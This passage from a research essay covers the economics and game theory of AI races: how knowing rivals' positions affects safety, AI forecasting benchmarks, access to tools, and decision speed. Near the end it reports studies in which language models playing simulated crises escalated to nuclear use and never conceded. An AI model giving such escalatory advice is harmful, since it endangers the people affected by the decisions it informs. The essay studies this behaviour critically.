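A near-tie, the most dangerous situation under public knowledge, becomes much safer when even a moderate amount of luck helps decide the winner. Under private knowledge, a little luck hardly changes a team's choice. The team knows only its own capability, so it faces a wide range of possible gaps between itself and its rivals, most of them too large for a small cut in safety to matter. As luck plays a larger part in the outcome, public knowledge therefore becomes safer than private knowledge.

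For a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is the most dangerous condition when decisiveness is above 6, and private knowledge is the most dangerous when it is below 6. That threshold applies only to those values, which allow a clean comparison because without luck the 2013 formulas give a 49.5% risk for both conditions. A version of the work about AI, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that the earlier warning about public information "only holds under high decisiveness". Even with luck, teams that know nothing run no more risk than teams that each know their own capability.

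Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The loser may run dangerous tests too, and each team then bears the full burden of its own precautions while sharing the benefit. In the first column of the earlier table, with no luck and no knowledge, the teams' safety level halves to 0.375 and the risk rises from 25% to 62.5% if both teams' precautions count equally. Whether the loser can also cause a disaster may therefore affect the risk more than what each team knows.

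In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly published their results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model predicts. This is weak evidence for the newer model, since laboratories may invest in safety for other reasons, and they choose what to publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. The more recent *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also includes luck. It models two countries competing for superintelligence, and the smallest lead guarantees victory only when technological uncertainty disappears.

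### The German bomb and other races

The race for the first atomic bomb shows the harm of not knowing a rival's position. Edward Teller, a physicist on America's Manhattan Project, feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team's calculations showed this was unlikely, but some physicists kept worrying until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the government's haste partly to its uncertainty about Germany's progress. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

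The Americans behaved as if Germany were close, but the gap was wide. A reliable account of both programmes would have shown them that they had time to be more careful.

It might not have been enough. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede, in a note citing Daniel Ellsberg, that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Enmity also mattered. They presume that the United States would have taken less risk if its competitor had been Britain, since a British bomb would have threatened it far less.

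The same history shows decisiveness rising over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish. Spending rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944, and Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that safety got a smaller share of the effort. The United States had also entered the war by then, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation. But the history suggests a danger with AI research assistants. A tool that makes research more predictable, by showing which approach will work and how long it will take, may make the race more decisive even if it reveals nothing about rivals.

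Information about competitors' positions can also start a race. Before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the Americans underestimated its progress and President Eisenhower gave speed a low priority. The launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. The Americans hurried, failed with a satellite in December and succeeded in January. By contrast, South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had assembled five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. The South African case is particularly weak because the country had no close competitor that could have sped up in response.

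A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence on how people behave when they can see who is ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

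Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held up. Players took unsafe moves just as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. If both players had just played safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose the unsafe move, but this effect was barely significant in one full regression (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It disappeared or reversed for players who had just made an unsafe move themselves. The reaction to an opponent's risk-taking is therefore better supported than the fear of falling behind that the paper's title stresses. Since every player could see the score and bore only a private risk, the experiment can't show whether hiding the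 score would prevent a shared disaster.

### Seeing a rival slow down

In the two race models above, each team chooses its safety level once. Real competitors watch one another and adjust, so an actor that wants to slow down can also use information about rivals to check whether they have slowed down. Amodei said in January 2026 that he would prefer a mutual slowdown but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

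*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at equal speed until they stop for good. As long as either continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits. When the danger is high enough, each would gladly stop if the other did too. But if news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and beyond a certain delay it can be rational for both to race forever. In the paper's numerical example, this happens when the news takes more than 15 units of time on average, while a disaster arrives after one unit on average. So when the firms trust each other to be rational, only extremely slow news produces this outcome.

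Distrust makes speed matter much more. Suppose each firm gives its rival only an 8% chance of being the rational kind, and otherwise expects it never to stop. In the same example, three things can happen, depending on the average delay:

- If it is longer than about 2.3 units, rational firms can agree to stop together on a fixed date, although they may also race for ever.
- If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race until disaster, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.
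- If it is shorter than about 0.6 units, a firm gains by stopping first, because a rational rival would soon find out and follow.

A moderately good monitoring tool can therefore be worse than a poor one, while an excellent one is better than either.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms change speed at any time. Danger arises only when the most capable system exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily with safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, they can hold to the pace of safety research even without learning promptly of each other's progress. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on how each firm expects the other to respond.

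They also suppose that rivals can see a firm's new capabilities only after a delay, as when a laboratory uses a model internally before releasing it. In the middle range of danger, the firms can hold to the slower pace only if the delay is short, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead. With profit and discount rates from one of their examples and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of time above the threshold, their formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.6 units, just over half the average wait for a disaster at that rate. Racing remains an equilibrium however short the delay, so prompt information makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

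The firms in both papers know from the start how dangerous the technology is. Few race models deal with uncertainty about the danger, or with the effect of hazard information, meaning information about how likely or how bad a shared disaster would be. Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) comes close. Its competitors push an unsafe activity without knowing the level beyond which it threatens them all. In equilibrium they all choose the same level, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. This suggests that a warning would change little if it persuaded everyone except that player.

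*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. If a disaster would harm every competitor equally no matter who caused it, its size does not affect the choice between racing and waiting, so learning that it would be worse gives no one a reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, greater danger favours restraint, because a firm that holds back can expect its rival to do the same.

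An older model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), lets competitors learn by waiting. States choose whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. The state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it isn't very capable. A state's position in the race therefore still matters even when waiting would teach everyone something useful.

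### When to build a position tool

A tool that reports competitors' positions lowers the risk when it corrects a false belief that the race is close. It raises the risk when it reveals a real near-tie in a race where small leads decide the outcome and losing would be very bad for the loser. A builder can rarely tell beforehand which the tool will find, so the decision has to rest on the average effect across possible results. In the model without luck, moving two teams from private to public knowledge adds 2 percentage points of risk in the first column of the table and 8 in the third, but removes 11 in the second. More luck in the race strengthens the case for publishing.

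Publishing only the reassuring results would not solve the problem. If a tool reported only large gaps, competitors would soon learn that the absence of a report meant a close race.

A better design might report whether competitors are keeping to an agreed pace without ranking them. For example, inspectors could confirm that two laboratories had both stayed below a limit on computing power, but not reveal which had the better model. Each laboratory would then have the assurance it needs to hold back, but little help in judging how small a cut in safety would put it ahead. Inspectors would have to confirm this quickly, especially when the competitors distrust each other.

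None of this shows that information about position helps cautious actors more than racing ones, since the main models give every team the same goals. An extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues lets states differ in how much they fear a disaster. In it, the more fearful state takes fewer precautions when its rival is less fearful than when its rival is equally fearful. An accurate report that a reckless competitor is close behind could therefore make a cautious actor race.

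## Who can afford the tool and who gets it first

The race models give every team its knowledge free of charge. In reality a good forecast costs money, and an actor that can't afford it, or gets it a year late, gains little from its accuracy. The cost has five parts, and AI progress makes only some of them cheaper:

- Model access is permission to use a strong AI model. Older models become cheap or free, but developers charge more for the newest ones and can refuse to sell them.
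- Inference compute gets cheaper for a given amount of work, although users often respond by buying more of it.
- Private data, such as a laboratory's test results or a ministry's cables, doesn't get cheaper, because the owner keeps it from everyone else.
- Staff time falls in part. AI can search the news and draft questions, but somebody still has to decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer.
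- The ability to act on the answer doesn't get cheaper at all. A laboratory that sees an 80% chance of an accident can cancel the test, while a campaign group with the same forecast can only protest.

As AI gets cheaper, other expenses make up more of the cost of a forecast. If an analyst paid $60 an hour spends one hour on a forecast that uses $1.40 in AI fees, halving the fees lowers the total cost by about 1%.

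Private data may give the most lasting advantage. Forethought points out that analysing other people's motives is often most valuable where those people hide the most, and that automating this analysis gives them more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Nobody seems to know how large the advantage from private data is. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting tournament platform Metaculus, found no study that had tested AI forecasters on an organisation's internal questions with its internal documents.

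### AI forecasters against people

There is much more evidence on public questions. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, people who excelled in past forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best AI model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically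 level with superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The human data in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate, which it lists as a caveat. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same criticism more forcefully, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. ForecastBench gives the AI systems the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. Of 527 entrants by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse than that price. No entrant reliably beat it, and neither did the superforecasters.

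Some systems look better on past questions. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes one that significantly beat a baseline built on crowd estimates and matched the superforecaster median on 400 questions that had already been settled. Metaculus distrusts such tests because later information can leak into the search results.

Metaculus' own tournaments avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet. They compare a team of the best bots with a team of Pros, people Metaculus picks for their track record. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20 against the Pros, which on a yes-or-no question means they gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. In Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, from early 2026, the score was −1.25, or about 99%, and the difference was not statistically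 significant. Metaculus found that nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In a separate contest open to the public that spring, one bot came 33rd against 1,130 people. It also came 33rd against the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so part of its high rank came from answering more questions than most people did.

Prediction markets remain hard for AI to beat. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models with prices on the Manifold prediction market on the date each model's training data ended, so the market had no later news to draw on. The models' Brier scores, which measure forecast error, were still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines several forecasts. On busy markets, the system scored 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. A weighted mix of the two,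 with about a third of the weight on the AI, scored 0.106, which is better than either alone.

These results suggest that a good AI forecaster now beats most members of the public and comes close to a team of experts on public questions that resolve within months. But where a busy market exists, its price is about as good a forecast and is free to read, so the tool adds most on questions that no market covers.

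AI forecasting is also cheap. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 tournament, the makers of the top 15 bots spent about $1.40 per question, and prizewinners in the bottom half spent $0.50. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents follow 330 questions through three months of replayed news. One run of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cost about $50, or 15 cents per question. The test was hard, with answers such as the name of Nepal's next prime minister, and the best model, GPT 5.5, got 25% right.

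### What extra spending buys

Surveys of bot makers give mixed evidence on whether spending more helps. In autumn 2025 Metaculus found that winning bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, and the others about 7. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* reports that in spring 2026 the correlation between cost per question and score was only 0.17 across 39 bots, too weak to distinguish from chance. Neither survey shows that spending more causes better results, because people who spend more may also take more care.

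Controlled comparisons are more informative. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's average score from 4.6 to 11.3. Goel and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 improved as they raised its reasoning effort, except that the highest setting did no better than the one below it. An agent that could search repeatedly also got twice as many questions right as one that received the results of a single search.

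Another way to spend money is to run the same forecaster many times and average the results. In *AIA Forecaster*, this improved accuracy sharply up to five forecasts and only modestly from five to fifteen. This is expected if the runs are independent, because the expected Brier score of an average of *n* forecasts is then *B* + *V*/*n*, where *V* is the error from random differences between runs and *B* is the error that every run shares. On one set of questions, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and an average of ten scored 0.1140, which implies that *V* is about 0.0047 and *B* about 0.1135. The first tenfold increase in spending therefore removes 0.0042 of error, while the next would remove only 0.0004 and the one after that 0.00004.

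A nearly free correction improved the score more than the first tenfold increase did. AI forecasts tend to sit too close to 50%, so the system moves them away from 50% with a fixed formula that turns 70% into about 81%. This improved the score for the average of ten from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). The correction may not work for every system, since bots that adjusted their forecasts this way did slightly worse in Metaculus' spring survey, though not significantly.

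Whether spending levels off depends on whether someone can check the answers. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates the difference for a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. The majority answer from three attempts is right 35% of the time, and from 101 attempts only about 2%, because more attempts make the model's usual mistake more likely to win the vote. But a user who can recognise a correct answer needs only one good attempt, and ten attempts produce at least one 99% of the time. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, also reports that the chance of at least one right answer keeps rising with more attempts, while the accuracy of voting levels off and can fall.

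Finnveden noted that builders usually get better feedback than analysts, so builders keep benefiting from larger budgets. A research assistant that builds things should therefore give a rich laboratory a larger advantage than a forecaster would, which is another reason for cautious funders to start with forecasting.

### Why a price cut can leave the gap unchanged

Suppose a tool gets 60% of questions right with $1 of inference compute per question, and each tenfold increase in spending adds 4 percentage points. A campaign group can spend $10 per question, and an AI company can spend $10,000. The group gets 64% right and the company gets 76%, a gap of 12 points.

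If compute becomes ten times cheaper, both can buy ten times as much, so both gain 4 points and the gap is still 12. In general, accuracy is *α* + *σ* log₁₀(budget/price), where *α* is the starting accuracy and *σ* is the step. The gap between the two actors is *σ* times the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets, so it doesn't depend on the price. The table compares this with a case in which accuracy can't rise above 80%, perhaps because the rest depends on chance or on facts that no search can find.

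| Price of compute | Group | Company, no ceiling | Gap | Company, 80% ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 64% | 76% | 12 | 76% | 12 |
| One-tenth | 68% | 80% | 12 | 80% | 12 |
| One-hundredth | 72% | 84% | 12 | 80% | 8 |
| One-thousandth | 76% | 88% | 12 | 80% | 4 |
| One ten-thousandth | 80% | 92% | 12 | 80% | 0 |

The gap starts to close only when the company reaches the ceiling and the group keeps improving. Subsidizing the group alone narrows the gap sooner. At today's price, credits that multiply the group's budget by ten cut the gap from 12 points to 8, but the group would need a thousand times its original budget to close it completely.

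A price cut can help a cautious actor even if the gap in accuracy between it and a racing actor stays the same. A regulator that needs 70% accuracy to justify an inspection reaches it once the price falls to a hundredth of its original level, however accurate the company's results are. The gap matters more when one actor's gain is another's loss, as in trading or negotiation.

Cutting the price for everyone does not necessarily make the world safer either. If the cut led the cautious actor and the racing actor to make four more good decisions each, the chance of disaster would rise by 1.2 points if the tool were the project planner from the earlier table, and fall by 0.8 points if it were the fault finder.

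The evidence on averaging and reasoning effort suggests that a given model's accuracy has a ceiling, at least for forecasting. Rich actors still have an advantage because they can ask more questions. At $1.40 each, $10 buys seven forecasts and $10,000 buys about 7,100, enough to follow every supplier, rival and pending law. Each new model also raises the ceiling, so whoever gets it first moves ahead again.

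### Whether the rich get richer

Forethought worries about users who outspend everyone else on inference compute, partly because their advantage could compound. Better foresight brings in money, which buys still better foresight. In the example above, this would happen slowly. Even if the company's lead made its budget grow 20% a year faster than the group's, the ratio of their budgets would take almost 13 years to grow tenfold and add another 4 points to the gap.

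Access could become unequal faster if AI systems also build the tools. Forethought argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that as AI automates research, compute may become the main limit on making a good forecaster or fact checker, so the best tools may come from actors with a lot of money. It calls the danger "epistemic power concentration", in which whoever has the best tools uses them to win money or political influence and stays ahead. A company might also keep its best tool for itself, and then lower prices wouldn't help anyone else.

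The same essay argues that building a good tool for tracking misinformation now takes editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If cheap AI can replace both, irresponsible organisations can build the tool just as easily.

So far, forecasting tournaments don't show well-funded teams doing better than others. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament, including two of the top three. In the autumn tournament, some top-ten bots had taken less than 40 hours to build, and others more than four months of full-time work. But the prize pool was only $50,000, so a hedge fund with a better system had little reason to enter.

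Open-weight models are one way to widen access, because anyone can run them and a developer can't take them back or raise their price. Lightning Rod Labs' *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) claims that the company's small model comes close to superforecasters while running on a single graphics processor in the customer's own cloud. That is a vendor's claim, but the design would let a ministry use secret documents without sending them to an AI company. In Goel and colleagues' harder test, the open-weight models tested with standard software scored worse than they would have by making no forecasts. Better software, which a small group can write or copy, raised them above that level.

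Falling prices and subsidies have also widened access. Wilson and Bash of Metaculus report that in early 2025 most participants didn't use OpenAI's o1 reasoning model because of its cost. By that autumn, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used a frontier model. Metaculus thinks the bot makers had learned how much the choice of model matters, and lower prices may have helped. Flat-rate subscriptions can also act as a subsidy. Goel and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on a plan costing roughly $220 a month, and guess that paying by the token could have cost about ten times as much. The provider can end such a plan at any time.

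Small groups could also test tools instead of building them. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money publish evaluations of the large companies' products, which would cost less than competing with those companies and would give them a reason to be honest.

The hobbyists' success still depends on a few suppliers. The ten highest-placed bot makers in the spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. OpenAI could hurt their results more by withholding its next model than by doubling its price.

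### Giving defenders access first

Developers do withhold models, and the usual argument for it is that defenders need a head start. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. If the software's maintainers need 60 days to make repairs, they will finish in time if they get the model 90 days before everyone else, but not if a rival releases an equally capable model after 45 days. The head start therefore lasts only as long as the developer's lead over the next company, which gives a developer that wants to protect defenders a reason to stay ahead.

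In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source groups that maintain widely used software, with credits to help pay for it, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general sale. OpenAI instead limited access to certain capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, while the version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access later through a programme called Daybreak.

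Holding back a whole model also withholds its forecasting and analysis, which a regulator or a small research group might have used well. Holding back a single ability leaves the rest available, but this works only if users can't get around the model's refusals by arguing with it.

Neither approach restricts the developer, which always has the model first. A laboratory that gives defenders 90 days of early access may have been using the same system in its own research for longer. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors is a small restriction on the developer. A stronger restriction would give outside evaluators and regulators a forecasting or planning tool before the developer's own strategists could use it.

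### Deciding who counts as cautious

At present the seller decides who gets a tool first. Anthropic and OpenAI have safety reasons for choosing carefully, but they also face pressure from customers and competitors. Their choices show how hard it is to separate cautious actors from racing ones. Google and Microsoft, which were among the first companies to get Mythos Preview, defend software that billions of people use, but they are also competing to build more capable AI.

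The value of a screening process depends on what it tests. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants for a planning tool, 80 would use it cautiously and 20 would use it to race. Each cautious user lowers the risk by one unit, and each racing user raises it by four.

| Rule for granting access | Cautious users approved | Racing users approved | Net reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80 | 20 | 0 |
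| A test of conduct that is right 90% of the time | 72 | 2 | 64 |
| The same test, after half the racing users learn to pass it | 72 | 10 | 32 |
| Established customers only, half of each group | 40 | 10 | 0 |

A check on identity or commercial standing, as in the last row, may keep out criminals, but it does not distinguish cautious companies from racing ones. It is also likely to exclude the students and hobbyists who did so well in the Metaculus tournaments, since few of them have legal staff to handle the paperwork.

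Governments could decide who gets access instead of the developers, but they may be racing too. An American agency would probably approve American laboratories and refuse Chinese ones, regardless of what either planned to do with the tool. An independent panel would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it would depend on the developer for information about what the model can do.

Any of these bodies would do better to judge users by their conduct than by their character. They could require users to accept inspections and report accidents, and withdraw access from those who stopped. They could also approve specific uses rather than customers, and let an outside auditor read the logs. A company might then get a planning tool to prepare a pause in training, and lose access if the auditor found it was planning a faster release.

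## Whether the tool rewards patience or speed

A user with a good planning tool must still decide how long to spend with it. More time usually gives a better answer, because the user can check more sources and ask the question in different ways. A ministry drafting rules for a new kind of AI system loses little by taking another day, but a company that expects a rival to release the same product next week could lose the market. Racing actors therefore lose more from each day of thought, because they care most about their competitive position, which weakens while they think.

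A small model shows how a faster tool affects racing and cautious actors. A right decision is worth 100 points and a wrong one nothing. After *t* days of thought, the chance of being right is 1 − exp(−*kt*), where *k* measures how quickly thinking raises that chance. The racing actor loses 20 points for each day of delay, and the cautious actor loses 2. With a daily loss of *c* points, the expected result is 100(1 − exp(−*kt*)) − *ct*.

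An actor should stop deliberating when another day of thought would lose more points through delay than it adds. After *t* days, thinking adds 100*k* exp(−*kt*) points a day. If each day of delay loses *c* points, the best time to stop is ln(100*k*/*c*)/*k*, or at once if 100*k* is less than *c*. When *k* is 0.1, thinking never adds more than 10 points a day. The racing actor loses 20 points a day by waiting, so it doesn't deliberate at all, while the cautious actor deliberates for about 16 days.

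| *k* | Racing actor's days | Chance of being right | Net points | Cautious actor's days | Chance of being right | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 16.1 | 80% | 47.8 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 80% | 47.8 | 3.9 | 98% | 90.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 98% | 90.2 | 0.6 | 99.8% | 98.6 |

A tool that raises *k* from 0.1 to 1 adds about 48 points to the racing actor's score and 42 to the cautious actor's, so the uplift gap slightly favours racing. But the tool also makes caution worthwhile for the racing actor, which used to act without thinking and now gets four decisions in five right. The racing actor's new score equals the cautious actor's old one because the result depends only on *c*/*k*, so thinking ten times as fast exactly offsets losing ten times as much from delay.

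Whether this makes a disaster less likely depends on what the racing actor was getting wrong. Everyone is safer if it was releasing systems that it would have held back after a day's thought, but if it was choosing slow routes to a dangerous system, the tool helps it get there sooner. By the rule given earlier, risk falls only if the risk added by each point the racing actor gains is less than 0.89 times the risk removed by each point the cautious actor gains.

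### How robust the racing actor's advantage is

Which actor gains more depends on the size of the speed-up. Starting from a *k* of 0.1, the cautious actor gains more from any speed-up of less than about eight times. Doubling *k* gives the cautious actor 19 points and the racing actor nothing. Very fast tools mostly help the racing actor. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 gives the racing actor another 42 points and the cautious actor only 8, because the cautious actor was already right almost every time.

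The model also makes snap judgements too inaccurate, since an actor that decides at once is always wrong. If both actors instead have a 50% chance of being right before they start thinking, the original tool is worth about 12 points to the racing actor and 30 to the cautious one, which turns the racing actor's small advantage into a large disadvantage.

The quality of snap judgements depends on experience. *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), a research review, describes how experienced firefighters, pilots and infantry officers cope with time pressure by recognising a familiar pattern and imagining how a response would play out, instead of comparing many options. This works when the situation resembles earlier ones. Nobody has experience of a technology that doesn't exist yet, so a racing laboratory's snap judgements may be least reliable about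 the systems that could cause a disaster.

### Using the saved time to move sooner

So far we have assumed that the tool doesn't change how dangerous delay is. But if rivals have the tool too, they also finish sooner, and each day of delay becomes more dangerous. Game theorists call this a pre-emption game. Everyone would do better work by waiting, but the first to move takes most of the prize, so each moves early for fear that the others will move first. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published an influential model of such a game in 1985, about firms deciding when to adopt a new technology.

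Suppose a firm's project has a quality of 1 − exp(−*kt*) after *t* days, but a rival may finish first, at a rate of *h* per day, and take everything. If the firm takes *h* as given, it does best to release the project when its quality reaches *k*/(*k* + *h*).

| Who has the faster tool | *k* | *h* | Days before release | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| This firm only | 1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 91% |
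| Both firms | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 50% |

If only one of two competing firms has the tool, it uses some of the time saved to improve its work. If both have it, they release work as poor as they would have without it, in a tenth of the time.

Competition between scientists has a similar effect. Hill and Stein (2024), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a field with objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, based on facts known before the project began. They found that scientists finished structures near the top of that scale more than two months faster than those near the bottom, and that the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

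To check whether harder proteins simply produce worse structures, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that were meant to cover a wide range of proteins and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The link between high potential and low quality was weaker among these groups, which suggests that racing caused part of the drop in quality. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. In the version published in 2025, Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

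Armed forces often treat speed as an aim in itself. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, taught that a side wins by observing, deciding and acting faster than its opponent. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, note that supporters of AI for managing battles promise a decisive advantage in fast, complex wars, but that speed can be a weakness in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow events down so that tempers can cool. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers debated in secret for six days before he announced a naval blockade of Cuba. He later said that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act on the first day.

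If two hostile states both use AI to cut a decision from a day to an hour, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both have less time to discover that a warning was false. Early choices can also be hard to reverse. In the race experiment described earlier, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players who made an unsafe move in the first round were more likely to make unsafe moves later, although the association was only marginally significant in their fullest analysis.

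### Language models in simulated crises

No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. But strategists already use these models for advice, as Kenneth Payne of King's College London points out in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Researchers have therefore tested how the models behave in invented crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models by having eight copies of each play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Conflicts escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and a few ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on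 about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they first simulated a discussion between the players or simply stated their actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, so adding a discussion stage doesn't guarantee deliberation.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about deadlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. Each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 is using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is threatening a strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

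| | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's highest action in a game (median) | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude's highest action in a game (median) | about 850 | about 850 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. It reached all-out war twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation escalated a less extreme choice. None of the models ever made a concession.

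The deadlines also made the models' forecasts less accurate. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to victory. It interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakening resolve, and then lost to a nuclear threat. A forecaster with a good record in slow conditions may therefore fail when the actors whose behavior it predicts run out of time.

These results come from only twenty-one games, and the deadlines were tied to particular stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the plot. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, which made restraint a losing strategy. The games show that one model's restraint could disappear under a deadline, but not that deadlines generally make AI advisers more warlike, since Claude was just as aggressive without them.

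*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a much larger scale. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23% across models. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the share for three of the eight models.

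When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. An official who asks once and acts may be following advice that would change if they asked the same model again a minute later. Asking five times and showing the disagreement would take seconds, so even a racing actor has time for this check. The benchmark can't show whether the answers were good, because the questions had no agreed right answer, and a single question doesn't capture how the sides in a crisis respond to each other.

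Urgent wording in a request can also affect how much a tool reasons. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models shorten their reasoning when the task is urgent, perhaps because they understand something about time, or perhaps only because they associate "quick" with "brief". *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that AI negotiators reached more deals when every turn reminded them of the urgency than when they could see a countdown. A racing user who marks every request as urgent may therefore get less careful analysis without noticing. Developers could prevent this by setting a minimum amount of reasoning for serious questions, whatever deadline the user gives.

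### People with a chatbot and a deadline

The crisis simulations mostly leave out the person taking the advice. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as a city councillor. Each participant read seven documents of mixed reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and only the 10-minute limit felt rushed. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgements of the sources, and lost points for errors.

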